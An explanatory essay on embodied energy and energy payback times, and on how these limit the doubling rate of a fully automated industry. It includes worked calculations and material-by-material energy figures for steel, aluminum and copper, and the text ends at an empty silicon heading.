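# Embodied energy of machinery and the energy limit on how fast automated industry could double

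## What embodied energy has to do with how fast industry can double

Embodied energy is all the energy it takes to make a thing, from ore in the ground to finished product. For a steel beam it includes the diesel in the mine trucks, the coal in the blast furnace and the electricity in the rolling mill. Engineers usually state it per kilogram of product. A power plant that runs long enough produces as much energy as it took to build. The time this takes limits how fast an industry can grow on its own energy, because the energy for every new machine and power plant has to come from existing plants.

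Forecasts about robots have given people a reason to work out this limit. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a robot workforce that builds more robots would take one to a few years for each of its first doublings, and days or weeks for later ones. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US statistics on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. These estimates rely on factory values, wages, the production methods of 2017 and, for the fastest cases, the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. Prices change and methods improve, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these inputs. The energy limit is one of the few checks on such forecasts that rest on physics, because turning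 ore into metal takes a certain minimum of energy whoever or whatever does the work.

### Units

The joule, the basic unit of energy, is small, so embodied energy is usually given in megajoules (MJ, millions of joules). Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body averages about 100 watts over day and night, according to Penn State's teaching page *Unit Conversion*. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy delivered by 1,000 watts in an hour, which is exactly 3.6 MJ. A 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours, an example from the engineers' association IEEE, uses 6 kilowatt-hours, or 21.6 MJ.

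The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a million million megajoules). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (19 million million watts).

### A panel that repays itself in ten days

Energy payback time is how long a power plant must run to produce as much energy as its construction took. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an essay in a series that Binder published in 2026, gives the example of a hypothetical solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day, an average of about 116 watts. Its energy payback time is ten days.

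Suppose someone owns 100 of these panels and uses all their output to make more. On the first day the fleet yields 1,000 MJ, enough for ten new panels. On the second day 110 panels yield 1,100 MJ, enough for eleven more. After seven days the fleet has about 195 panels, and it passes 200 during the eighth. The fleet grows by the same fraction each day, a tenth, so its growth is exponential and its doubling time stays the same however large it becomes. If new panels start work continuously instead of in daily batches, the fleet doubles in 6.9 days, which is the payback time multiplied by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because the first new panels are already helping to make others before the ten days are up.

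Only panels that take less energy to make or yield more could bring this fleet's doubling time much below seven days; better management could not. A real fleet would take longer to double, because the example leaves out the energy needed to build mines, factories and robots, and because a panel returns no energy until it is finished and installed.

Real panels are far slower. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth 2026), a regular survey from the German solar institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location, and a working life of about 20 years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year payback allows a doubling about every eight months. The long working life matters very little to the growth rate, because a fleet that doubles every eight months is more than a thousand times larger before its first panels are seven years old.

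### What "automated" and "energy-self-sufficient" assume

In an automated industry, robots and computers do all the work, so a shortage of labor never holds up construction. Today it would, because, as Binder points out, extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder adds that people currently consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Forethought expects an array of machines, spread over many factories, that together can make all of their own parts, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The industry must then supply the energy embodied in its robots and chips, as it does for its other products.

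An energy-self-sufficient industry takes no energy from outside and imports no machines. Today's solar industry does not meet this strict condition, since panel factories run on whatever the local grid supplies. With outside energy, a fleet of panels can grow as fast as outsiders are willing to support, and its payback time does not limit its growth. Imported machines have the same effect, because someone else has already spent the 100 MJ needed to make each imported panel. The limit therefore matters mainly once the new industry is large compared with the economy around it, because that economy can then no longer supply much of the energy or machinery the industry needs to grow.

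*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from one state to the other. Each year, investors divert a fraction of an ordinary economy's output to an autonomous sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. A larger fraction puts the sector further ahead at any given date but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, so it makes sense to study the self-sufficient case without first settling how the industry got started.

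The calculation also assumes that the owners reinvest everything. If the owner of the hypothetical panels uses half of their output for other things, the fleet grows half as fast and takes about 14 days to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates a doubling time of about a year for a whole economy under the same assumption. When it allows for consumption, the estimate rises to around two years at moderate saving rates.

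### Why fuel in the ground does not count

A coal plant burns far more energy than it delivers, which seems to mean that it can never repay anything. The answer lies in what counts as energy invested. IEA PVPS, the solar power research programme of the International Energy Agency, publishes the standard rules, and IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021) include a worked example for one kilogram of coal:

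| Item | Energy (MJ per kg of coal) |
|---|---|
| Energy in the coal itself | 25.2 |
| Mining, processing and delivering the coal | 2.3 |
| Building, running and dismantling the plant (this kilogram's share) | 0.11 |
| Electricity produced | 8.6 |

Excluding the energy in the coal itself, the plant takes 2.4 MJ of inputs and returns 8.6 MJ, about three and a half times as much. Counting the coal raises the inputs to 27.6 MJ, which would imply that a society ends up with less energy by building more coal plants, whereas historically societies that built more of them ended up with more.

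The smaller total is the right one for a question about growth. IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020) define investment as energy diverted from other uses, so they leave out the sunlight that falls on a panel. The diesel and electricity used to mine the coal count as investment because they could have been used to make steel, but the energy in the coal itself was not available for any use until the coal was mined.

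The exemption covers only the flow the plant itself uses. Coal that a steelworks burns to make the plant's girders counts in full, because miners had already mined it and another buyer could have used it.

The drawback of this rule is that the ratio does not show how long the fuel will last. IEA PVPS gives the analogy of a predator that catches its prey with very little effort and drives it to extinction within a season.

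### Primary and delivered energy

The two common ways to count electricity are as delivered energy and as primary energy. Delivered energy is what reaches the user, so a kilowatt-hour from the socket counts as one kilowatt-hour. Primary energy is the energy in the fuel burned to generate it. A coal plant loses about two-thirds of its fuel's energy as waste heat and a gas plant loses about half, so the same kilowatt-hour takes roughly 3 kilowatt-hours of coal or 2 of gas (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*).

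Solar power burns no fuel, so its primary energy depends on an accounting convention. The Energy Institute used to multiply solar electricity by about 2.5 to show how much fossil fuel it would have replaced, but now counts only the electricity itself. This cut the primary energy recorded for 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity from 250 terawatt-hours to 100, though Ritchie and Rosado note that nothing physical had changed.

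This would be a bookkeeping detail if it did not reach into payback times. Most published figures for embodied energy are in primary energy, while a panel produces electricity, so one side has to be converted before anyone can divide one by the other. IEA PVPS convert the output:

*payback time = (materials + manufacture + transport + installation + end of life) ÷ (yearly electricity ÷ grid efficiency − yearly operation and maintenance)*

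Everything on the right is in primary energy except the yearly electricity, and dividing that by grid efficiency converts it to primary energy. Grid efficiency is the electricity a country's grid delivers per unit of primary energy it takes in, typically about 0.3 where most plants burn fuel. In an IEA PVPS example, a square meter of solar installation requires 3,130 MJ of primary energy over its life and delivers an average of 880 MJ of electricity a year. Dividing 880 by 0.3 gives about 2,930 MJ of primary energy a year, so the payback time is roughly 13 months. Without the conversion, it would come out as more than three and a half years.

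The answer therefore depends partly on the grid the panel joins. European Union rules long counted a unit of electricity as 2.5 units of primary energy by default, a value the European Commission traces to a 2006 directive. The *Commission Delegated Regulation on revising the primary energy factor for electricity* (2022) cut the default to 1.9. If the 3,130 MJ and the panel's output stayed the same, this change would lengthen the example's payback time from 1.4 to 1.9 years.

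Delivered energy is the better measure for an industry that runs on its own solar panels, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* prefers it. The primary energy convention counts a panel's output as the fuel it saves at another power plant. A self-sufficient solar industry has no such plant to turn down, so its electricity should count only for the work or heat it provides in a motor or furnace.

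How much this matters depends on the form in which the energy was supplied. If all the energy embodied in a panel came as electricity, the two counts would agree, because the embodied energy and the panel's annual output would shrink by the same factor. The counts differ when manufacturers burn fuel directly for heat. If half of the 3,130 MJ is furnace fuel, and electric heating replaces it joule for joule, the panel needs 1,565 MJ of heat plus about 470 MJ of electricity. That is about 2,035 MJ delivered, which makes the payback time 2.3 years instead of 13 months. The even split is only illustrative, and an electric furnace may well need less energy than the burner it replaces. Still, a factor of two is large enough to matter when converting a published payback time into a doubling time.

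### Speed and final size

Embodied energy affects how long each doubling takes, while the number of doublings possible depends on sunlight, land and minerals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts the output of solar panels covering all of the world's land at about 6,000 terawatts. That is about 300 times today's energy supply, or a little more than eight doublings. The comparison is loose because most of today's 19 terawatts is fuel, while the panels would deliver electricity. Forethought instead estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could support about a hundred trillion robots running at 100 watts each. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been built so far, which leaves room for about thirty doublings.

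A faster-growing industry would reach these same ceilings sooner. The eight doublings from today's energy supply to full use of the land would take about eight years at one doubling a year, and two months at the pace of the invented panels.

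## From energy payback time to doubling time

The arithmetic that gave the hypothetical ten-day panels a doubling time of 6.9 days works for any power plant. Call the payback time *τ* (tau). With τ in seconds, a one-watt plant embodies τ joules. A fleet with a total output of *P* watts that spends everything on new plants therefore adds *P/τ* watts of capacity every second:

*dP/dt = P/τ*

The growth rate is therefore *λ = 1/τ*, and the doubling time is 0.693/λ. With a payback time τ of one year, λ is 1 per year, so the fleet doubles in 0.69 years and is 2.72 times as large after one year.

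If the owners reinvest only a share *r* of the output, λ falls to *r/τ*. At a one-year payback, a fleet that always puts 1% of its output into growth takes about 460 years to grow a hundredfold. Growth is much faster if 1% is only the starting share. *A Question of Boundaries* (2023), a pair of blog posts on net energy, considers a civilization that diverts 1% of its energy into new panels and then reinvests everything those panels yield. The new panels must grow 10,000-fold to reach a hundred times the original supply, which takes 9.2 years. The share of the whole fleet's output that is reinvested starts at 1% and climbs toward 100% as the new panels outnumber the old.

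### Lead time and plant life

A plant yields nothing while it is under construction. Suppose builders spend all of a plant's embodied energy at one moment and the plant starts up after a lead time *L*. The plants that start today then come from energy the fleet produced a time L ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(−λL), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Plants also wear out. If each one runs for a time *T* and then stops, today's fleet consists of every plant that started within the last T years. Adding these up over all ages *a* gives

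*P(t) = ∫ P(t − L − a)/τ da, for a from 0 to T*

and putting in exponential growth turns this into

*λτ = exp(−λL) × (1 − exp(−λT))*

With partial reinvestment, the right-hand side also carries the factor r.

Since λ appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. For a one-year payback, a half-year lead time and a long plant life, a guess of λ = 0.70 per year makes the right-hand side exp(−0.35), or 0.705, so the guess is nearly right. Doubling then takes about a year, compared with 0.69 years if there were no lead time.

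Lead time matters more as payback gets shorter. If the payback time falls to a tenth of a year and the lead time stays at half a year, the doubling time falls only to about 95 days, whereas with no lead time it would be 25 days.

The effect of a deployment delay on growth depends on how long the average panel waits. *A Question of Boundaries* calculates that a one-month delay cuts yearly growth from a factor of 2.72 to 2.61. Its formula fits panels that leave the factory in monthly batches, so the average panel waits only two weeks. If every panel waited a full month, the factor would be 2.52.

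A plant's lifetime matters only when it is close to the payback time. With a one-year payback time and no lead time, a two-year lifetime lowers the growth rate λ from 1 to 0.80 per year, and a one-year lifetime stops growth because each plant produces only as much energy as it took to build.

### The machines that use the power

The industry must also build the robots, furnaces and presses that turn electricity into more plants. Say they embody *e* joules per kilogram and draw *p* watts per kilogram on average. One watt of generating capacity then runs 1/p kilograms of machinery, which embodies e/p joules. Each new watt costs τ joules for the plant and e/p joules for the machines, so

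*λ = 1/(τ + e/p)*

The term e/p is the time a machine takes to draw as much energy as went into making it. For a machine that takes 100 MJ/kg to make and draws 10 watts per kilogram, e/p is ten million seconds, or 116 days. Adding a one-year payback for the power plants gives 481 days, and the industry doubles in about 333 days, compared with 253 for the power plants alone.

If the same machines stood idle most of the time and averaged 1 watt per kilogram, e/p would rise to 3.2 years and the doubling time to 2.9 years. Wasteful machines would not speed up growth, even though a higher p shrinks e/p, because the power that machines draw is part of the embodied energy of whatever they make. A machine that needs more power for the same job therefore raises τ and e as well as p.

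### Programs that grow too fast to deliver anything

People first worried about such equations in connection with nuclear power. *Non-nuclear futures* (Lovins and Price, 1976), a book from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, included an essay by Price on "dynamic energy analysis", which adds up the energy that a whole program of plants uses and produces over time. Each plant may eventually produce as much energy as it took to build, but a growing program always has other plants under construction that have produced none. If the program grows at a rate *g* and each plant has an energy payback time τ, construction uses a fraction *g*τ of the program's output and leaves 1 − *g*τ for everyone else. With a payback time of five years and growth of 20% a year, construction uses all of the output.

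In papers from 2008 onward, the engineer Joshua Pearce called this energy cannibalism. Pearce was concerned with climate policy, because if a low-carbon technology grows too fast, fossil plants have to supply the energy to build it. According to No Tech Magazine, such a technology cuts emissions only while its growth rate is below the inverse of its payback time. Pearce put that limit at about 10% a year for nuclear power in the United States.

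Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, distinguished two growth rates for a fleet: the critical rate, at which it delivers no net energy, and a lower, optimum rate, at which it delivers the most. A simple version without lead time or wear shows why an optimum exists. After *H* years, the surplus of a fleet that grows at rate g is proportional to exp(gH) × (1 − gτ), which is largest when g = 1/τ − 1/H. If the payback time τ is one year and the horizon *H* is ten years, the optimum rate is 0.9 per year, and the fleet uses nine-tenths of its output for growth throughout. An automated industry that runs only on its own energy and reinvests all of it grows at the critical rate.

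The solar industry ran such a deficit while it was growing by 20 to 70% a year, using more energy than its panels produced. Slides from the MIT Energy Initiative's *Making Good Energy Choices* (2016) put the year it broke even between 2012 and 2014, and the year it made up its earlier deficits between 2015 and 2017.

### Why running energy comes off the output

Pearce's payback time covers all the energy a plant needs over its life cycle, including decades of fuel supply. This is too strict for estimating how fast plants could multiply, because the energy to produce later fuel can come from the electricity the plant generates once it is running. The energy to make its girders, by contrast, must be supplied before it starts.

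*A Question of Boundaries* therefore defines an energy replication time:

*energy replication time = up-front energy ÷ (power produced − power used in running)*

Panels that take 1 megawatt-year to build, produce 1.1 megawatts and use 0.1 megawatts in upkeep have a replication time of one year. The posts also give the example of a fusion reactor that yields 1,000 megawatts and needs 100 for its lasers. The reactor's own output would power the lasers, leaving 900 megawatts to build the next reactor.

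The standard solar formula from IEA PVPS also subtracts operation and maintenance in this way, but it adds the energy for dismantling the plant to the investment. The replication time leaves dismantling out. This makes no practical difference in a fleet that doubles every year, because the fleet is 34 million times larger when a panel is scrapped after 25 years than when it was installed.

The same reasoning helps decide which inputs to count. The posts count the minimum energy needed to reproduce the plant. They include roads for delivering panels but exclude the rest of the road network and the installers' living standards, because these can wait until the growth is over. Tyner (1988) used a much wider boundary that included energy embodied in labor, government and financial services, and argued on that basis that nuclear power at best returns the fossil energy used to set it up. A study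 of a whole society might include those items, but an industry without human workers would need very few of them.

### Why lifetime energy return does not determine growth

Most of the literature on net energy uses another figure, energy return on investment (EROI). This is the energy a plant delivers over its life, divided by the energy needed to build, run and dismantle it. An EROI of 6 means the plant delivers six joules for each joule invested.

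EROI weights a joule produced in a plant's thirtieth year the same as one produced in its first. Suppose two solar panels each generate their embodied energy in one year and need no upkeep, but one lasts 10 years and the other 30. Their EROIs are 10 and 30, yet fleets of either grow at practically the same rate.

*Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* (Kessides and Wade, 2011) gives the opposite case, in which two energy sources have the same EROI but very different growth. In its data, coal and wind power both have an EROI of 6. Construction uses 0.4% of a coal plant's lifetime output and operation uses 16.3%, mostly to mine and ship coal. For a wind turbine, construction uses 10.6% and operation 6.1%. The energy payback time for construction is therefore 0.15 years for coal and 3.39 years for wind. Pearce's rule, which counts all lifetime inputs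 as up-front energy, would give coal a payback time of five years.

Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, a longer working paper, cover seven power sources. They calculate payback time as *τ = q/(φ(1 − h))*, where *q* is the energy needed to build a unit of rated capacity, *φ* is average output as a fraction of rated capacity, and *h* is the fraction of output that goes into running the plant. In the symbols used above, their growth rate is

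*λ = ½ × { −(1/L + 1/T) + √[ (1/L + 1/T)² + (4/L)(r/τ − 1/T) ] }*

This model treats time differently from the earlier equation. Each year, a constant fraction of the plants under construction is finished, regardless of when work began, and a constant fraction of working plants retires, regardless of age. Some plants therefore start up almost at once, which makes sources with long construction times look better. Others retire young, which makes sources with long payback times look worse. The last column of this table shows the results of the earlier equation, with a fixed lead time and plant life, for the same inputs. Both columns of doubling times assume a reinvested share of 20% and a plant life of 30 years.

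| Source | EROI | Payback time (years) | Construction time (years) | Doubling time, Kessides and Wade (years) | Doubling time, fixed lead time and life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 17 | 0.09 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Natural gas | 21 | 0.09 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Coal | 6 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear | 24 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Hydro | 50 | 0.45 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Wind | 6 | 3.39 | 1 | 28.5 | 18 |
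| Solar panels | 5 | 4.76 | 1 | 82.9 | 46 |

The coal result looks like an error, since Kessides and Wade's inputs and formula give about 1.6 years. The sources rank in the same order with either figure. Hydro has by far the highest EROI but ranks fifth in growth.

Their point about EROI holds up well, but Kessides and Wade acknowledge that their inputs for renewables, from a 2002 International Energy Agency study of plants in Japan, are outdated. In the working paper they already try newer ones. A payback time of about a year for wind cuts the doubling time to 4.8 years, and 1.7 to 2.7 years for solar panels gives 9 to 18 years. Their formula gives 4.9 years with today's solar payback of about one year, and about eight with the 1.6 years that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* derives from US input-output tables. If the owners reinvest everything, the one-year figure allows a doubling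 in about 1.2 years, including a year of construction.

So solar's disadvantage against coal has shrunk from a factor of more than sixty to about four. Kessides and Wade blamed the disadvantage on "deep physical limits", namely that sunlight and wind are dilute and intermittent. But the gap has narrowed because panels now take less energy to make, even though sunlight is as dilute as it was in 2011.

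The old inputs also undermine a historical claim in the working paper. Kessides and Wade calculate that wind power could grow by at most 23% a year if all its output were reinvested. It grew by 28 to 42% a year from 1998 to 2002, so they conclude that fossil and nuclear plants must have supplied some of the energy for that growth. With their updated payback time, the limit would be about 83% a year. Wind may well have drawn on outside energy, but its growth rate doesn't prove that it did.

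### Energy that a producer uses itself

Analysts disagree on how to count energy that a producer burns in its own operations, such as gas that runs the pumps on a gas field. *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) compares three formulas. If a field produces 10 units of energy and burns 4 of them itself, it delivers 6 units to the outside world. The equipment it needs embodies 1 unit.

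| Formula | Calculation | EROI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: own use counts as both output and investment | 10 ÷ (1 + 4) | 2 |
| Standard: own use counts as investment only | 6 ÷ (1 + 4) | 1.2 |
| External: own use counts as a production loss | 6 ÷ 1 | 6 |

Norway and Cavalié argue for the external formula because the 4 units never reach society, so society never invests them. The choice of formula can greatly change the result. For US oil and gas in 2007, the standard formula gives an EROI of about 11 and the external formula gives 15 to 24. For Chinese coal between 1995 and 2010, the standard formula gives 25 to 35 and the external formula gives 85 to 220.

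Some critics object that the external formula can give a wasteful producer a high value, as long as it wastes only its own fuel. Norway and Cavalié reply that a high value correctly reflects a large surplus, and that the efficiency of the process should be measured another way. In the example, the field has 5 units left after replacing its equipment. The external formula gives this result (five-sixths of the 6 units delivered), and so does the internal one (half of the 10 units produced). The standard formula gives the wrong result, since an EROI of 1.2 suggests that only a sixth of the energy is left over.

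For growth, the external formula agrees with the energy replication time, since both count up-front energy as the investment and subtract the plant's operating energy from its output. Operating energy still slows growth, because a field that needed no gas for its pumps would deliver 10 units instead of 6.

Norway and Cavalié convert energy bought from another producer into the investment behind it by dividing by the supplier's EROI. Ten units of electricity from a source with an EROI of 20 would count as half a unit of investment. But all ten units are still unavailable for building anything, so a growth calculation has to subtract them from the combined output of both producers.

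### A growth model in which energy makes energy

In the equations so far, energy is the only scarce input. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, adds energy to a standard economic growth model alongside labor and capital, and asks when solar power could raise output per person without further technical progress.

How fast solar output can grow depends first on whether energy can replace the other inputs in making panels. If energy is a poor substitute for labor and machinery, solar output can at best grow as fast as population, and output per person shrinks if panels yield too little energy. If energy is a good substitute and panels yield enough of it, energy gradually replaces the other inputs. Energy supply then grows at a rate of r/τ − 1/T, which is the reinvested share times the yearly return on energy invested, minus the rate at which panels wear out. Kessides and Wade's formula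 gives the same rate when construction takes no time.

Robots make the condition easier to meet. When robots and energy make both the panels and more robots, growth no longer requires energy to be an unusually good substitute for anything. Panels only have to be productive enough, and the required productivity is lower if robots are easy to build and last a long time. Robots and panels must grow at the same rate, because whichever fell behind would hold back the other. The equation with e/p already assumes this by fixing the number of watts per kilogram of machinery.

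Lemoine's December 2025 draft leaves the numerical part unfinished, so it does not establish whether today's panels would pass the test. Its simulations do give another reason not to infer growth from EROI. Lemoine measures EROI for the whole economy at each moment, and a value of 1.01 is just enough to keep up with population growth. In a run where the number of panels per person grows explosively, EROI falls to about 1.05 because energy has become abundant, not scarce.

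In that run, output per person grows by only 0.2 to 0.3% a year, because people still do part of the work of turning energy into final goods and the number of workers per person does not rise. In Lemoine's model, the growth rate of output per person equals the growth rate of energy per person multiplied by energy's share of production costs, divided by the combined share of energy and labor. If energy accounted for 5% of costs and labor for 60%, output per person would grow one-thirteenth as fast as energy per person. If labor's share fell to zero, as it would in a fully automated industry, the two would grow at the same rate.

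## Energy needed to produce steel, aluminum, copper and silicon

The energy payback time of a power plant and the energy embodied in a machine both depend on the energy needed to produce each kilogram of material. Steel, aluminum, copper and silicon go into nearly every solar farm, power line, motor and robot. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for producing each of them, and better technology could save at most the difference between that minimum and current energy use.

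### What chemistry requires

Iron, aluminum and silicon occur in the ground mainly as compounds with oxygen. Iron ore is largely hematite (Fe₂O₃), refiners turn bauxite into alumina (Al₂O₃), and quartz is silicon dioxide (SiO₂). When one of these elements combines with oxygen, it releases a fixed amount of free energy (energy that can do work), and separating the two again takes at least that much.

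Forming one mole of hematite releases 742 kilojoules (kJ, thousandths of a megajoule). It contains 0.1117 kg of iron, so the thermodynamic minimum is

*742 kJ ÷ 0.1117 kg = 6.6 MJ per kg of iron*

The same division gives 29 MJ/kg for aluminum (1,582 kJ ÷ 0.0540 kg) and 30 MJ/kg for silicon (856 kJ ÷ 0.0281 kg). These values assume that the materials start and finish at room temperature and that the process runs infinitely slowly.

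Smelting usually uses carbon, which releases 394 kJ per mole when it binds oxygen as carbon dioxide. Each mole of hematite needs 1.5 moles of carbon, which supply 591 of the 742 kJ required. The remaining 151 kJ is 1.3 MJ per kg of iron. Using carbon also lowers the minimum to 18 MJ/kg for aluminum and 16 MJ/kg for silicon.

The lower figures exclude the energy in the smelter's carbon. A growth calculation counts that carbon as energy invested, so it should use the higher figures. An industry that runs on solar electricity has to supply the full 6.6, 29 or 30 MJ.

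### Steel

About 72% of the world's steel comes from blast furnaces, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*. Steelworks first roast the ore into lumps and bake coal into coke. In the furnace, the coke burns to carbon monoxide, which removes oxygen from the ore. The liquid iron absorbs some carbon, and a jet of oxygen then burns most of it off, leaving steel.

Two other routes end in an electric arc furnace. One uses natural gas to remove the oxygen while the ore is still solid, which gives "direct reduced" iron for the arc furnace to melt. The other simply melts scrap. Worrell, Price and colleagues (2007), in *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors*, give a breakdown for the most efficient plants in commercial use:

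| Step (MJ per kg of steel, delivered) | Blast furnace | Gas reduction | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing ore and coke | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Removing the oxygen | 12.2 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Steelmaking | −0.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Casting into thin slabs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total, delivered** | **14.8** | **16.9** | **2.6** |
| **Total, primary** | **16.3** | **18.6** | **6.0** |

Steelmaking after a blast furnace has a negative energy value because burning off the carbon releases more energy than the step uses. The primary energy total for gas reduction looks too low because it includes only 9.2 MJ for removing the oxygen, while the energy delivered is 11.7 MJ. Primary energy cannot be less than delivered energy, so the true total is probably 21 MJ or more.

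Ordinary plants use much more. IRENA puts the average blast-furnace route at 24.2 MJ/kg in 2023. *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025), from the industry's international association, worldsteel, puts the average for all steel at 20.95 MJ/kg in 2024. These averages are probably in primary energy. If blast furnaces averaged 24.2 MJ/kg, the other 28% of steel must have averaged about 13 MJ/kg, which is too high for production that mostly melts scrap unless electricity is counted as the fuel used to generate it.

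Neither average includes mining. worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, from May 2026, estimates that mining, preparing and shipping raw materials account for about 10% of the total energy used to make steel by the blast-furnace route. Including these steps brings steel made from ore to about 27 MJ/kg of primary energy, or roughly 25 MJ/kg of delivered energy.

Coal supplies 70 to 80% of the energy on this route. In theory, 0.16 kg of carbon can remove the oxygen from a kilogram of iron, but steelworks use around 0.6 kg of coal. Coke, which is made from the coal, also fuels the furnace, and its lumps hold up the column of ore so that gas can pass through. Much of the excess carbon leaves in burnable gas, which steelworks capture and use to meet more than 60% of their energy needs.

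Steelmakers used about 50 MJ/kg in the 1960s and have since more than halved that figure, but nearly all of the improvement came before 2007. The average was 20.1 MJ/kg in 2007, fell to 19.5 in 2018 and has since risen to about 21, so the 2007 breakdown is less out of date than its age suggests.

Hydrogen can replace both coke and gas. Removing the oxygen takes 54 grams of hydrogen per kilogram of iron, and a typical electrolyzer uses about 180 MJ of electricity to make a kilogram of hydrogen, so the hydrogen requires nearly 10 MJ. Preparing the ore and melting the iron take about 3 MJ more. Heating the ore and sustaining the reaction add perhaps 2 MJ, because the reaction with hydrogen absorbs heat, whereas the reaction with carbon monoxide releases it. *Energy-carbon comprehensive efficiency evaluation of hydrogen metallurgy system* (2025) finds that this difference makes a hydrogen plant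 less energy-efficient than a conventional gas-based one when the gas is hotter than 950°C.

Making steel with hydrogen takes roughly 15 MJ/kg, nearly all of it electricity. This is about the same delivered energy as the best blast furnaces use. On a coal-fired grid, the primary energy is about 45 MJ/kg, far more than for a blast furnace, but that figure is irrelevant to an industry that runs on its own solar panels.

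### Aluminum

Aluminum production has two energy-intensive stages. Refiners dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, filter out the impurities, then crystallize and roast the alumina (aluminum oxide). Smelters dissolve the alumina in molten salt at about 960°C and pass a current through it. Aluminum collects at the bottom of the cell, while the oxygen combines with the carbon anodes that carry the current in.

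Most of the energy used in refining is heat. The world's refineries used 1,188,250 terajoules of fuel in 2024 to make 138.59 million tonnes of alumina, according to International Aluminium Institute data in AlCircle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption hit 1 million TJ in 2024*. That is 8.6 MJ per kg of alumina, or 16 MJ per kg of aluminum, since each kilogram of metal needs 1.9 kg of alumina. The energy needed depends heavily on the type of ore. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Primary Aluminum Production* (2025), bauxite of the kind used in the United States dissolves at 145°C, while the Chinese kind needs 260°C and five times the pressure.

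The same study reports that smelting aluminum takes 13,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne in China and 15,000 in the United States, or 49 and 54 MJ/kg. China's smelters are the most efficient among the regions it compares. Producing the alumina and smelting it take 65 to 70 MJ/kg of delivered energy in total, which agrees with the World Economic Forum's figure of about 70. Worrell and colleagues gave 70.6 MJ/kg as best practice in 2007, so good plants then were about as efficient as ordinary ones now. Their figure for primary energy, which includes losses in generating electricity, was much higher, at 174 MJ/kg, because most of the energy used is electricity.

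These totals seem to leave out the anodes, which the cell consumes. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a model of Germany's energy transition, includes 12 MJ of coke per kg of aluminum. Adding that coke brings the full figure to about 80 MJ/kg delivered.

The German model also shows that carbon anodes save electricity but use a similar amount of energy as coke. The model includes a future cell with anodes that do not burn away, which saves the 12 MJ of coke but needs 14 MJ more electricity. The theoretical difference in electricity is 11 MJ, based on minimums of 29 MJ without carbon and 18 MJ with it.

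Most of the remaining loss comes from electrical resistance. Every volt across a cell adds 10.7 MJ per kg of aluminum, so the carbon-assisted minimum of 18 MJ corresponds to 1.7 volts. The 49 MJ that Chinese smelters use would correspond to 4.6 volts if no current were wasted. The excess energy becomes heat, some of which keeps the salt molten. Smelters could lower the voltage by running less current through each cell, but they would need more cells for the same output.

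### Copper

Copper differs from the other three because its main ores contain sulfur instead of oxygen, and burning sulfur releases energy. Breaking up a mole of chalcocite (Cu₂S), one of the simpler ores, takes 86 kJ, but burning its sulfur to sulfur dioxide releases 300 kJ. In principle, a smelter could gain 1.7 MJ for every kilogram of copper. Starting from copper oxide would take at least 2.0 MJ/kg.

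In practice, most of the energy goes into getting the mineral out of the rock. Binder notes that a mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, which means an ore grade of about 0.5%. Mills grind the rock to grains about a tenth of a millimeter across, so that air bubbles in a water tank can lift out the copper-bearing grains. Grinding typically takes about 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, or about 3,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of copper (11 MJ/kg).

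The energy needed for grinding, per kilogram of copper produced, is inversely proportional to the ore grade. Grinding would take 22 MJ/kg at 0.25% copper and 54 MJ/kg at 0.1%. If a fast-growing industry exhausted the best deposits, the energy embodied in its copper would therefore rise, unless it found a way to separate the mineral grains using less energy.

The concentrate that leaves the mine is roughly a quarter copper, and the remaining steps take less energy. In the smelter, the sulfur and iron in the concentrate burn and supply much of the heat. Refiners then hang slabs of the resulting impure copper in an acid bath, where a current dissolves them and deposits pure copper on other plates. This last step, electrorefining, needs only about 0.3 volts, or 0.9 MJ/kg, because the copper starts and ends as metal.

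In the German model, primary copper takes 9.2 MJ/kg of delivered energy, a little over half of it electricity. Germany mines almost no copper, so this is presumably the energy to smelt and refine imported concentrate. Adding 11 MJ/kg for grinding ore brings the total to 20 MJ/kg, not counting fuel for blasting and hauling. Binder uses 37 MJ/kg for the whole route from mining to refined metal. This is probably also delivered energy, since the same list gives 76 MJ/kg for aluminum.

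### Silicon

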